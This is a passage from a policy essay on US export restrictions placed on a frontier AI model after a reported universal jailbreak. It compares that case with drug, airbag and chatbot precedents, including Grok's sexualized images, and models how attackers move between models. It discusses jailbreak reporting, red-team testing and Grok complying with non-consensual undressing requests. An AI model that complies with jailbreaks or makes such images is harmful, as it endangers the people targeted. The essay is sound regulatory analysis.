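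This history gives some officials a possible motive, but it doesn't show that the people who met on June 12 acted on it. Suing many agencies at once made it likely that any later order would come from a defendant. Officials had also tested Fable 5 before its release and, according to Axios, had not objected, though an administration looking for a chance to hurt Anthropic could have done so then.

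The restriction is harder to justify by Fable 5's capabilities, because officials knew about them before June 9. The government's best explanation is that Amazon's report changed its view of the safeguards.

GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, which is strong evidence that officials were not applying a rule about jailbreaks. It could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, and it had previously had a universal jailbreak. Its continued sale is much weaker evidence that officials held a grudge against the restricted developer, because a rule about Mythos-level capability would not have covered GPT-5.5.

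OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was a better test. On June 26, OpenAI released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was "at the request of the US government" and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, the restriction ended in July after the Commerce Department's testing center ran more tests, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions.

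| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| How | An order that threatened penalties | A request |
| Access during the restriction | None | A limited group of partners |
| Period without general public access | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9, the announced launch date |
| What ended it | A new classifier and promises to cooperate | Further tests and meetings |

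Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the limits on GPT-5.6 as the answer to whether Anthropic was getting special treatment. They do show that the government also restricted OpenAI's launch, and the restrictions on the two companies lasted for similar lengths of time. But officials only asked OpenAI to limit its model, whereas they gave Anthropic an order, and OpenAI's customers didn't lose a model they were already using.

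Some of that difference may have an innocent explanation. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so the government could limit its release without withdrawing an existing product, and OpenAI agreed to the request. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and didn't commit to withdrawing it. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. Because the request to OpenAI came after two weeks of criticism, it may reflect a policy that officials worked out, or found convenient to adopt, only after acting against Anthropic.

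The evidence fits a rough capability limit better than a campaign against one company, but both could have played a part. Officials may have had real concerns about Mythos-level models and also been quicker to coerce a company they already distrusted. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is harshly critical of the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main objection is that the administration's secrecy and history with Anthropic give the public little reason to trust its motives.

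Under *Olech*, Anthropic probably could not win just by showing that the government had mixed motives, since the government usually needs only one rational reason. Mixed motives could matter more in a retaliation claim, where the dispute would be over whether the government would have issued the same order to a company it had no quarrel with.

### Licensing in practice

After the restrictions on both companies, several critics concluded that the United States had begun to license frontier models without passing a law. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a "voluntary framework" for sharing models with the government before release and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Before the action against Anthropic, a commentator in Just Security wrote that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would immediately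 block any attempt. Ten days after the order, the administration used an existing export statute to impose a license requirement on two models, then lifted it before any court had stopped it.

The White House rejects this description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This is formally true of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request, but Kessler's testimony makes that agreement look less voluntary. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order. A developer that knows about this testimony and the June order will find it hard to refuse a similar request.

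Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this approach the worst version of a licensing system because officials acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. That criticism fits the Fable 5 order better than the later treatment of GPT-5.6, which involved government testing and took place before the public launch. The lack of an agreed threshold is a problem in both cases. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

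A licensing system can be fairer than a series of letters because every developer has to meet the same conditions, but only if developers know what those conditions are. If the standard is secret, a company whose release the government delays can't tell whether its competitor met a requirement it missed or had better relations with the White House. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of detecting it.

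### Good reasons, bad reasons and the record

A regulator can have good reasons for acting against one firm first. The firm's model may be more capable, so the same flaw does more harm. The firm may have refused to fix a flaw that its competitors agreed to fix. Or the regulator may lack the staff to act against every firm at once and so begin with the most dangerous case.

Officials may also single out a company for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as to punish it for a lawsuit or contract dispute, or to help a competitor. Even without malice, they may act against a company just because someone reported its flaw first. Enforcement then depends on which companies have the most active critics, and companies are rewarded for reporting their competitors' flaws and keeping quiet about their own.

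A press statement doesn't show whether the reason it gives is sincere. In June, officials and their allies cited a jailbreak, a refusal to fix it, the model's exceptional capability and possible use by foreign military intelligence. Transformer, citing Axios, reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps in a few weeks. These explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. A new classifier would be enough if the jailbreak was the problem, but not if the government needed time to strengthen its defenses.

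A published record could separate the reasons:

| Reason given | What the government should publish | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | Tests in which the jailbreak yields something that competitors' models can't produce, and the capability limit that applies to everyone | An equally capable model stays on sale with a similar flaw |
| Refusal to repair | The request, the evidence and deadline that came with it, the developer's reply, and any requests to competitors | Officials never asked competitors with the same flaw to fix it, or gave the developer too little information to act |
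| Limited capacity | The order in which it will examine other models, with dates | The dates pass and no other developer hears from the regulator |

Officials have published no such tests of Amazon's jailbreak in the Fable 5 case. Dated copies of the messages between the two sides would settle much of the dispute over whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw.

Limited capacity is the weakest of the three reasons here. The FTC had to investigate each company and hold hearings, so it could reasonably begin with one, but Lutnick could have sent the same letter to five companies in an afternoon. Testing their models would have taken longer, though Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight models before the end of June. If the government lacked testers, it could have said on June 12 which models it would examine next.

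Officials can write a convincing explanation for almost any decision after they have made it. A capability limit published before a flaw appears is much better evidence of equal treatment than one published afterwards, because officials can't choose it to fit the company whose model has the flaw.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers and some intelligence about foreign users has to stay classified. But the government could withhold the prompts until the developer had fixed the flaw and still publish the test it used, the models it tested and the results. It could show the classified evidence to a judge or a congressional committee. Just Security similarly suggested in June that the Commerce Department explain the threat, the steps that would end the restriction, and how likely other models were to have the same problem. To explain that likelihood,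 officials would have had to examine competitors' models before or soon after they restricted Anthropic's.

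## One product or the whole class: medicines, airbags and earlier AI bans

Class-wide action is a restriction or repair order that covers every product with the same flaw. It would have addressed Anthropic's complaint about unequal treatment in June 2026. But a flaw is usually discovered in one product first, and regulators then have to find out which similar products have it too. They have faced this problem with painkillers, airbags and, twice, AI chatbots.

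### Painkillers and heart attacks

Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra are COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers developed to cause less stomach bleeding than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial in which patients taking it had about twice the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients on a placebo. The difference began to appear only after about 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed it.

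The FDA then reviewed the other drugs. It ran no new trials, but collected the existing ones and discussed them with outside advisers at a public meeting in February 2005. Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, summarize the evidence:

| Drug | Evidence of heart risk | Conflicting or missing evidence | Outcome |
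|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx (Merck) | About twice the risk on a placebo in one long trial | No significant difference in two long trials with Alzheimer's patients | Merck withdrew it in September 2004 |
| Celebrex (Pfizer) | 2.5 or 3.4 times the risk in one long trial, depending on the dose | Almost no difference in a nearly identical trial | It stayed on sale with a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind |
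| Bextra (Pfizer) | About twice the risk in patients who had just had heart bypass surgery | No long trials | Pfizer suspended sales in April 2005 at the FDA's request |

The FDA removed Bextra because it had a second risk beyond the heart risk it shared with Celebrex, and no proven advantage to make up for it. Jenkins and Seligman concluded that nobody could rank the three drugs by heart risk, and that Bextra's heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal. But Bextra also seemed to cause severe skin reactions more often than the other COX-2 drugs. The FDA had received reports of seven deaths, and doctors couldn't predict which patients would react. No study had shown that Bextra was better than any of the more than 20 alternatives.

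Pfizer made both drugs, so the FDA wasn't favoring one company over another, although the drug that stayed on sale was the bigger seller. US sales in 2004 were $3.3 billion for Celebrex and $1.24 billion for Bextra (The Washington Times, 2005). The FDA was stricter on Bextra than its own advisers, who had voted that the benefits justified keeping each drug on sale, by 31 to 1 for Celebrex and 17 to 13 for Bextra. *COX-2 Inhibitors* (2005), an article in the French drug bulletin *Prescrire*, gives a possible reason for the close vote on Bextra. It cites a New York Times inquiry which found that 10 of the 32 advisers had worked for the companies concerned. Without their votes, the panel would have backed withdrawing both Bextra and Vioxx.

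The FDA also widened the class. In several big trials, COX-2 inhibitors had shown no greater heart risk than ibuprofen or a similar older drug, which cast doubt on the theory that blocking COX-2 caused the heart attacks. Nobody had tested most of the older drugs for long enough to tell whether they were safer. The FDA therefore asked for a boxed warning on every prescription nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug except aspirin, which protects some patients' hearts. It also asked the makers of the older drugs to search their trial data for the same risk.

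This was hard on companies whose drugs had no evidence against them. But a long history on the market was little evidence that a drug was safe, because heart attacks are so common that doctors wouldn't notice a small increase. And if the warning had covered only COX-2 inhibitors, patients might have switched to older drugs that were just as dangerous. The FDA made these decisions just over six months after Merck withdrew Vioxx. European regulators also reviewed the COX-2 drugs as a class and formally recommended removing Bextra, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA's COX-2 Safety Plan*.

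### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflator is a small metal canister of explosive material that fills the bag in a crash. The Japanese supplier Takata sold many carmakers inflators that used ammonium nitrate, and some inflators burst and threw metal fragments at people in the car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Coordinated Remedy Order* describes how one carmaker's recall grew into the largest in the agency's history.

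Honda began the first recall in November 2008. Takata blamed a press at one of its factories, which implied that inflators made elsewhere were safe. In 2013 five carmakers recalled passenger airbags, and Takata again blamed manufacturing mistakes. Then six inflators outside those recalls ruptured, all in Florida and Puerto Rico. This suggested that heat and humidity were involved, and in June 2014 the carmakers agreed to act in the most humid regions. In November, after a failure outside those regions, NHTSA demanded that five carmakers extend their work on driver's airbags to the whole country, and ordered ten carmakers to hand over data. Takata refused to report the driver's inflators as defective that December and didn't admit a defect until May 2015.

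By then each carmaker was running its own repair program, and NHTSA called this a "patch-work solution" that might take too long. On November 3, 2015, almost seven years after Honda's first recall, NHTSA ordered 12 manufacturers to follow a common schedule for about 23 million inflators. The schedule ranked cars by risk, regardless of brand. It gave priority to cars with older inflators, cars in hot and humid places, and cars with a recalled inflator on the driver's side, where a rupture was most likely to kill. According to NHTSA, carmakers had to have parts on hand for the most urgent group by March 2016 and finish repairing the least urgent by the end of 2019.

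Ranking by danger can still put most of the pressure on one brand. NHTSA later warned that the airbags in certain Honda and Acura cars were far more likely to rupture than others in the recall, and told the cars' owners to call a dealer immediately.

NHTSA hired outside laboratories to check Takata's tests, and ten carmakers set up their own testing group. NHTSA issued its order before any of them had found the cause, because the ruptures were real and followed a pattern. Early in 2016, three research organizations told the agency that moisture and changes in temperature slowly damaged the explosive, so many more inflators would become dangerous with age. By December, the number of inflators already recalled or due for recall had risen to about 61 million, from 19 manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016).

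The tests also missed a dangerous inflator. In December 2015 a driver in South Carolina died when an inflator burst in a Ford Ranger. Ford had not recalled that type because none had ruptured in a testing program that included 1,900 tests on parts from humid areas. Even if all 1,900 tests had been on that type, zero ruptures would be consistent with a true rupture rate of up to about 1 in 600, or some 1,600 dangerous inflators in every million cars. Passing a few hundred attempts with one jailbreak is similarly weak evidence that a competitor's AI model is free of the flaw.

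The repairs went slowly. Takata would have needed more than two years to make the parts by itself, so carmakers turned to its competitors. Some cars got a new inflator of the same faulty design, which was safe for the time being but would need replacing again. NHTSA complained that some carmakers were slow to notify customers or gave the impression that the recall wasn't serious. By early December 2016, carmakers had replaced about 12.5 million of the 46 million recalled inflators, according to the US Department of Transportation. Eleven drivers in the United States had died by then.

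### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' data, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* traces the decision to a report 11 days earlier that a data breach had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) notes that the decision also followed months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT.

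The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30 to get the ban suspended:

- Explain to the public how it used personal data to train its models.
- Let people object to the use of data about them that it had obtained from others.
- Let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted.
- Show users the privacy notice before they signed up.
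- Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data.
- Give users a way to object to such training if it claimed a "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent.
- Ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

It also had to submit a plan for checking ages properly and run a publicity campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the ban.

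None of the nine conditions concerned the breach. Most dealt with practices that were not unique to OpenAI, since any company that trained a chatbot on web text had probably used personal data without telling the people concerned. The Garante's order applied only to OpenAI, but competitors could read it and work out what the authority might ask of them.

The Garante dealt with other chatbots in separate cases. It had restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, and it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. European data protection law already applied to all of these services, so the Garante could treat them alike without a new rule, but checking each one against the law takes staff and time.

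### Grok's sexualized images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use directly on his social network, X. From late December 2025, users asked it in huge numbers to undress people in photographs. The researcher Genevieve Oh tracked the images Grok posted on X for 24 hours in early January. TechSpot reports that Oh counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, compared with a combined average of 79 an hour for the other leading websites for such images. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an AI Forensics analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images, found that about half showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

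Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia followed a day later (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding better safeguards. The Philippines announced a ban on January 15, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Malaysia restored access after about two weeks, citing new security measures. Indonesia did so by February 1, after X committed in writing to prevent misuse, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Indonesian officials said they would keep checking and could suspend Grok again.

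Other tools could make such images. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a WIRED report that people had misused Google's and OpenAI's chatbots in this way before the scandal. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs.

But the major chatbots differed widely in how often they complied. After X announced new restrictions, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to put photographs of themselves and each other into sexualized or humiliating poses, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. In later WIRED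 tests, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused and Gemini gave mixed results, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Grok was therefore much easier to single out fairly than Fable 5. It did worse than its main competitors and lacked safeguards that they evidently had, so it would fail both an industry-relative baseline and a state-of-the-art standard. It might pass a baseline that included the undressing apps. However, Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times (2026) that earlier tools never had Grok's "ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

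#### The EU ban

Blocking Grok did not protect people whose classmates or colleagues used one of the apps. The European Union banned the whole class by amending its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban became law in July and began to apply on December 2. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

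The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans selling AI systems meant to make intimate images of real people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also bans selling a general system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. Adequate safeguards must both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The company must also respond to reports that people are getting around them. The regulation therefore bans an app made for undressing people but allows a chatbot with strong safeguards, even if someone occasionally gets past them.

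The ban covers more companies than the blocks of Grok did, but fewer images. Among images of adults, it applies only to realistic ones that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity, so many of Grok's bikini images would probably still be legal under it. Most of the images Reuters' reporters got might be legal too, since they didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex.

### From one firm to the whole class

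| Case | First action | Class-wide action | Time between them | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COX-2 painkillers | September 2004 | April 2005 | 6 months | Collecting and reviewing trials |
| Takata airbags | November 2008 | November 2015 | 7 years | Wrong explanations, missing data and Takata's resistance |
| ChatGPT in Italy | March 2023 | None; the authority took chatbots case by case | – | Each service needed its own investigation |
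| Grok | January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months | Passing a law and giving companies time to comply |

Four well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but their differences suggest why some regulators acted faster than others. The FDA was quickest because it already regulated all the drugs and other researchers had already run long trials on some of them. NHTSA also had power over every carmaker, but for years it lacked the evidence to act across the industry. The EU had plenty of evidence about Grok and the apps but no explicit ban. It might have taken even longer if lawmakers hadn't already been amending the AI Act.

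The Takata case shows the risk of attributing a flaw to one factory or firm. While people blamed a particular press, they had little reason to examine other inflators. Such explanations suit everyone involved, because the first company can call its problem isolated and its competitors can say it doesn't affect them. A regulator that hears of a jailbreak should therefore try it on other models before accepting either claim.

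Acting against one firm first was reasonable in these cases. Keeping Vioxx on sale until the FDA had finished reviewing Celebrex would have made little sense. The fairness of early action depends more on whether and how soon the regulator then examines the other products. By this measure the US government was fairly quick in June 2026, since it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic. But it did so because of GPT-5.6's capability, and it took no action on GPT-5.5.

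A regulator can also act on a whole class while treating its members differently. The FDA put a warning on the whole class and removed only the drug with an additional problem, and NHTSA required every carmaker to make repairs but prioritized the most dangerous cars. An AI regulator could send a new jailbreak to all developers in confidence, have each one test its models, and set repair deadlines according to risk. In the earlier example, where developers A, B and C have risks of 100, 5 and 40, A would have to repair its model first, then C, then B. If the jailbreak was minor, all three models could stay on sale in the meantime, and the regulator could withdraw any model whose developer missed its deadline.

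### How AI models differ

The FDA kept Celebrex on sale with a boxed warning, which makes sense because the patient who reads the warning is the one who might have a heart attack. A warning on an AI model does nothing for the people an attacker targets, so regulators can't copy that compromise. The nearest equivalent is to limit who may use the model, as the Commerce Department did when it let Mythos 5 return to selected organizations.

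Attackers also look for the weakest product. Humidity damaged each airbag regardless of whether other cars had been repaired, so NHTSA could leave the least urgent cars until 2019. But if an AI regulator gives one developer six extra months, attackers can move to that developer's model as soon as the others are fixed, so the deadlines would have to be much closer together than NHTSA's. The regulator would also have to keep secret which models still had the flaw, whereas NHTSA wanted as many owners as possible to know their cars were affected.

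A developer can repair a model on its own servers within weeks, as Anthropic did, without persuading millions of people to visit a dealer. A regulator also can't cite a shortage of parts as a reason to start with one company. Open-weight models are the exception. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to get it fixed, unlike the owner of a car with a faulty airbag.

AI models are also harder to group into classes. The faulty inflators all came from one supplier and used the same type of explosive. AI developers train their models separately, so a jailbreak may work on two models for different reasons, and a repair that works on one may fail on the other. Even for the painkillers, a shared mechanism was a poor predictor of which drugs were dangerous.

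Regulators in these cases could count ruptured airbags and heart attacks, and Oh could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. Computer network break-ins that involve a jailbroken model are harder to count, because the people responsible don't publish the results and investigators may never learn that they used AI.

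## How each threshold changes what developers and attackers do

When a regulator takes one AI model offline, attackers can move to another. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can leave the public worse off even if the flaw in the restricted model was real. Take the earlier example, in which the equally capable models of developers A, B and C fail 2, 5 and 40 times per million harmful attempts. Suppose attackers send 50% of their attempts to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. On average, they get dangerous help

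0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 10.5

times per million attempts.

If the regulator restricts A alone, A's attackers move to B and C in proportion to the attempts those models already receive. B then gets 60% of all attempts and C gets 40%, so the average rises to 19. If the regulator restricts C alone instead, the average falls to about 3.1.

Restricting A can still be right if its model is more capable. Let *h* be the harm from one dangerous answer by A's model, when an answer from B or C does 1 unit of harm. With all three models on sale, the harm per million attempts is *h* + 9.5. Without A, it is 19. Restricting A therefore reduces the total only if

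*h* > 9.5

The last column of this table uses the earlier example in which A's dangerous answers do 50 times as much harm:

| Model restricted | Harm per million attempts, equal capability | Harm per million attempts, *h* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 59.5 |
| A | 19 | 19 |
| B | 12.9 | 82.9 |
| C | 3.1 | 64.4 |

With *h* at 50, restricting A cuts the harm by about two thirds, while restricting C slightly increases it because C's attackers move to A. A regulator that enforced only a state-of-the-art standard would restrict only C, since C is the only developer that fails it.

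These results assume that attackers make as many attempts as before, that each attempt goes to only one model, and that failure rates stay the same when more attackers arrive. They also leave out what lawful users lose. If half of A's attackers give up instead of moving, the break-even value of *h* falls from 9.5 to 4.75. But if the models are equally capable, about 90% of A's attackers would have to give up before restricting A did any good.

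The result changes more if attackers are persistent. Suppose every attacker tries each request on all three models, and the models fail on different requests. About 47 requests per million then succeed on at least one model when all three are on sale, compared with 45 without A and 7 without C. Restricting A no longer backfires, but it hardly helps.

FAR.AI expects attackers to behave roughly like this. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a refused attacker who tries several models until he gives up, attracts attention or finds a weak one, but gives no data on how often each happens. Nobody has published an estimate of *h* for Fable 5, or data on where people who wanted to misuse it went in June.

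### Incentives to test and improve

Under an absolute bar, a developer's reason to test depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator restricts a model only after someone shows that it exceeds the limit, the developer benefits from testing less. C's model fails 40 times per million attempts, but a tester who makes only 10,000 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. If C instead has to show that its model is under a limit of 10 failures per million, 10,000 attempts are far too few, so C has a reason to test more.

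Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from recording a model's risks. Gleave cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such records might help plaintiffs prove negligence. His co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, possibly because xAI feared liability or because its safety team was overworked.

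A developer near the limit also has a reason to dispute the measurement. Fortune reports that Anthropic, for example, asked Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report. Even a company whose model exceeded the limit would do this if it hoped to find a sympathetic expert, so the regulator can learn little from a developer's objection. It needs a tester whom neither side chose for that particular dispute.

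A fixed limit also gives developers no reason to improve once they are safely below it. If the limit is 10, the regulator treats B's rate of 5 the same as A's rate of 2.

An industry-relative baseline gives developers a reason to let a competitor go first. The first company to release a model with a new ability may add a lot to what attackers can already do. That model then becomes part of the baseline, so a second company's model adds much less and may pass even if it is just as dangerous. Competitor clauses in developers' own policies create a similar advantage. But going first also wins customers, so a company will wait only if it expects to lose more from regulation than from the delay.

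OpenAI went second in June 2026, but customers still needed government clearance before they could use GPT-5.6 Sol, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report. This was not a clean test of whether going second helps, because officials seem to have applied a rough capability limit, which gives the second company no such advantage.

A baseline can also discourage developers from improving. If the limit is twice the median rate and B's rate of 5 is the median, the limit is 10. If B lowers its rate to 3, the limit falls to 6. B has spent money on safeguards and made its next release harder to approve.

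#### Yardstick competition

Economists have a partial solution. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) considers a regulator that sets prices for local monopolies. If the regulator covers each company's costs, no company has a reason to cut them. Shleifer's regulator instead sets each company's price at the average cost of the *other* companies, and pays it the average of what the others spent on cutting costs. A company's own price doesn't fall when it becomes more efficient, so it keeps every dollar it saves. In equilibrium, all the companies cut costs to the efficient level, even though the regulator doesn't know that level in advance.

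An AI regulator could similarly leave each developer out of its own baseline:

| Developer | Own rate | Average of the other two | Limit at twice that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 22.5 | 45 |
| B | 5 | 21 | 42 |
| C | 40 | 3.5 | 7 |

Only C fails, and B can now improve without tightening its own limit. But C's bad record makes the limits for A and B very loose, so B could become eight times worse and still pass. B also gets no reward for staying at 5, because a pass-or-fail limit rewards a developer only for moving from failing to passing. Under Shleifer's scheme, companies profit from every improvement. To get the same benefit, a regulator would need graded consequences, such as a fee that rises with each failure above the competitors' average.

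Shleifer's result also requires companies that are alike, or that differ in ways the regulator can measure and adjust for. They must not collude, and the regulator must be willing to let an inefficient company lose money. Frontier developers differ in capability and in who uses their models, and there are few enough of them that collusion would be fairly easy. They also compete for the same customers, unlike Shleifer's local monopolies. I think only the simplest part of his result is worth borrowing, which is that a developer's own rate should not count towards its limit.

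#### Raising rivals' costs

A state-of-the-art standard requires C to install the safeguards A and B already use, so C can comply by copying. A already meets the standard, so the regulator gives it no reason to go further. If competitors can copy A's next safeguard cheaply, A pays for the research and soon loses the advantage. If copying is expensive, A might profit from getting the standard to require that safeguard of everyone.

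*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) models a dominant company with smaller competitors that take the market price as given. When the competitors' costs go up, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant company can sell more or charge more. It can profit even if its own costs also go up, as long as the price it can charge rises by more. Suppose a compulsory monitoring system costs the dominant company $1 per unit of use and its competitors $3, and the market price rises by $2. The dominant company then earns $1 more on each unit, and its total profit rises if it doesn't lose too many sales. Unlike a company using predatory pricing, it doesn't have to sell at a loss first or drive competitors out of business.

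The strategy fails if the price can't rise, for example because customers switch to cheap open-weight models or to foreign companies outside the regulator's reach. It also fails if demand falls and the safeguard costs the leader as much as it costs everyone else.

David Sacks made this kind of accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Herrera and Nolan recount. The theory shows that such a strategy can be profitable, but not that Anthropic has one, because a company that sincerely fears its own technology would also ask for strict rules. Whether a company explains how its safeguards work and shares the data needed to build them is better evidence, because doing so lowers its competitors' costs. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement for sharing this information among members, including Anthropic,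 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Gleave had to ask for public information on how much they use it.

### The problem of being caught first

All three rules depend on somebody finding the flaw, and testers don't look equally hard at every model. Suppose A pays outsiders to attack its model and they make a million attempts, while C pays nothing and outsiders make only 20,000 attempts on C's. On average they find 2 failures in A's model and 0.8 in C's. A regulator who counts reports will act against A, although C's model fails 20 times as often. To correct for this, the regulator has to know how many attempts were unsuccessful, which a report about a successful jailbreak may not mention.

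According to Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the two models that FAR.AI could not break in July, so a rule triggered by jailbreak reports could easily restrict the best-protected models.

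Nondisclosure agreements partly shield those two companies, because a government might never hear of a flaw. Their programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbid participants to reveal what they find without consent, and Anthropic's does so even after the flaw is fixed. The drawback is that a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the others.

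In the filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" and of enforcement that competitors in a similar position might not face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning isn't proof of unfair treatment. It also concerns Anthropic's political positions more than its disclosure of flaws, and the company expects to keep speaking out.

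Developers could also conclude from June that they should give in quickly. One Axios source predicted that "companies will not screw with the White House". If so, companies would fix real flaws faster, but they would also be more likely to withdraw useful models because of mistaken reports. An agreed way to rate jailbreaks would reduce that risk, and a source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* said that one might have averted the export controls.

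#### Who gains from reporting

If customers move between models as attackers do in the example, B's market share doubles from 30% to 60% when the regulator restricts A. B therefore has a good reason to test A's model thoroughly and report what it finds. This can be useful because competitors have skilled testers, but it becomes a problem when B's model has the same flaw and the regulator doesn't check for it.

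If the regulator tests every model after each report, B can no longer gain by reporting a flaw that its own model also has. But B might then keep quiet about the flaw, and nobody would repair either model. The regulator could reduce this risk by promising not to penalize companies for shared flaws they report, as long as they repair their own models on time.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and the government at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix it in secret. Software security has had a similar coordination center since 1988. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix the problem, so a company's reputation would depend more on how fast it responded than on whether its model was the one in the first report.

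#### Amazon's several interests

Amazon, the source of the June report, says it invested $8 billion in Anthropic and then another $5 billion, and will invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain commercial goals. It sells Claude through its cloud service, and Anthropic has committed to running its models on Amazon's chips for a decade. But Amazon also develops its own models and sells access to those of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, under a deal described in Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

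Amazon had conflicting interests. The order threatened the value of its investment and stopped it from selling Fable 5, but customers who switched to GPT-5.5 could still buy it from Amazon. As a cloud company, Amazon also has to protect its own and its customers' systems from hackers. Its finances therefore don't show what it wanted, and there is no public evidence that it asked for export controls. Andy Jassy's warning covered all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, and an Amazon spokesperson said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" on security risks.

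Without knowing which other companies called officials, outsiders can't tell whether those companies stood to gain. A company with a conflict of interest can still be right about a flaw. If the government retested models across the industry, as CNAS proposes, a regulator wouldn't have to judge companies' motives.

Reporting also has drawbacks for the company that does it. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked about their company having "snitched", and Amazon stepped back from the later talks between Anthropic and the government. If partners conclude that a private warning can get a whole product taken offline, some may withhold it.

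### Racing models

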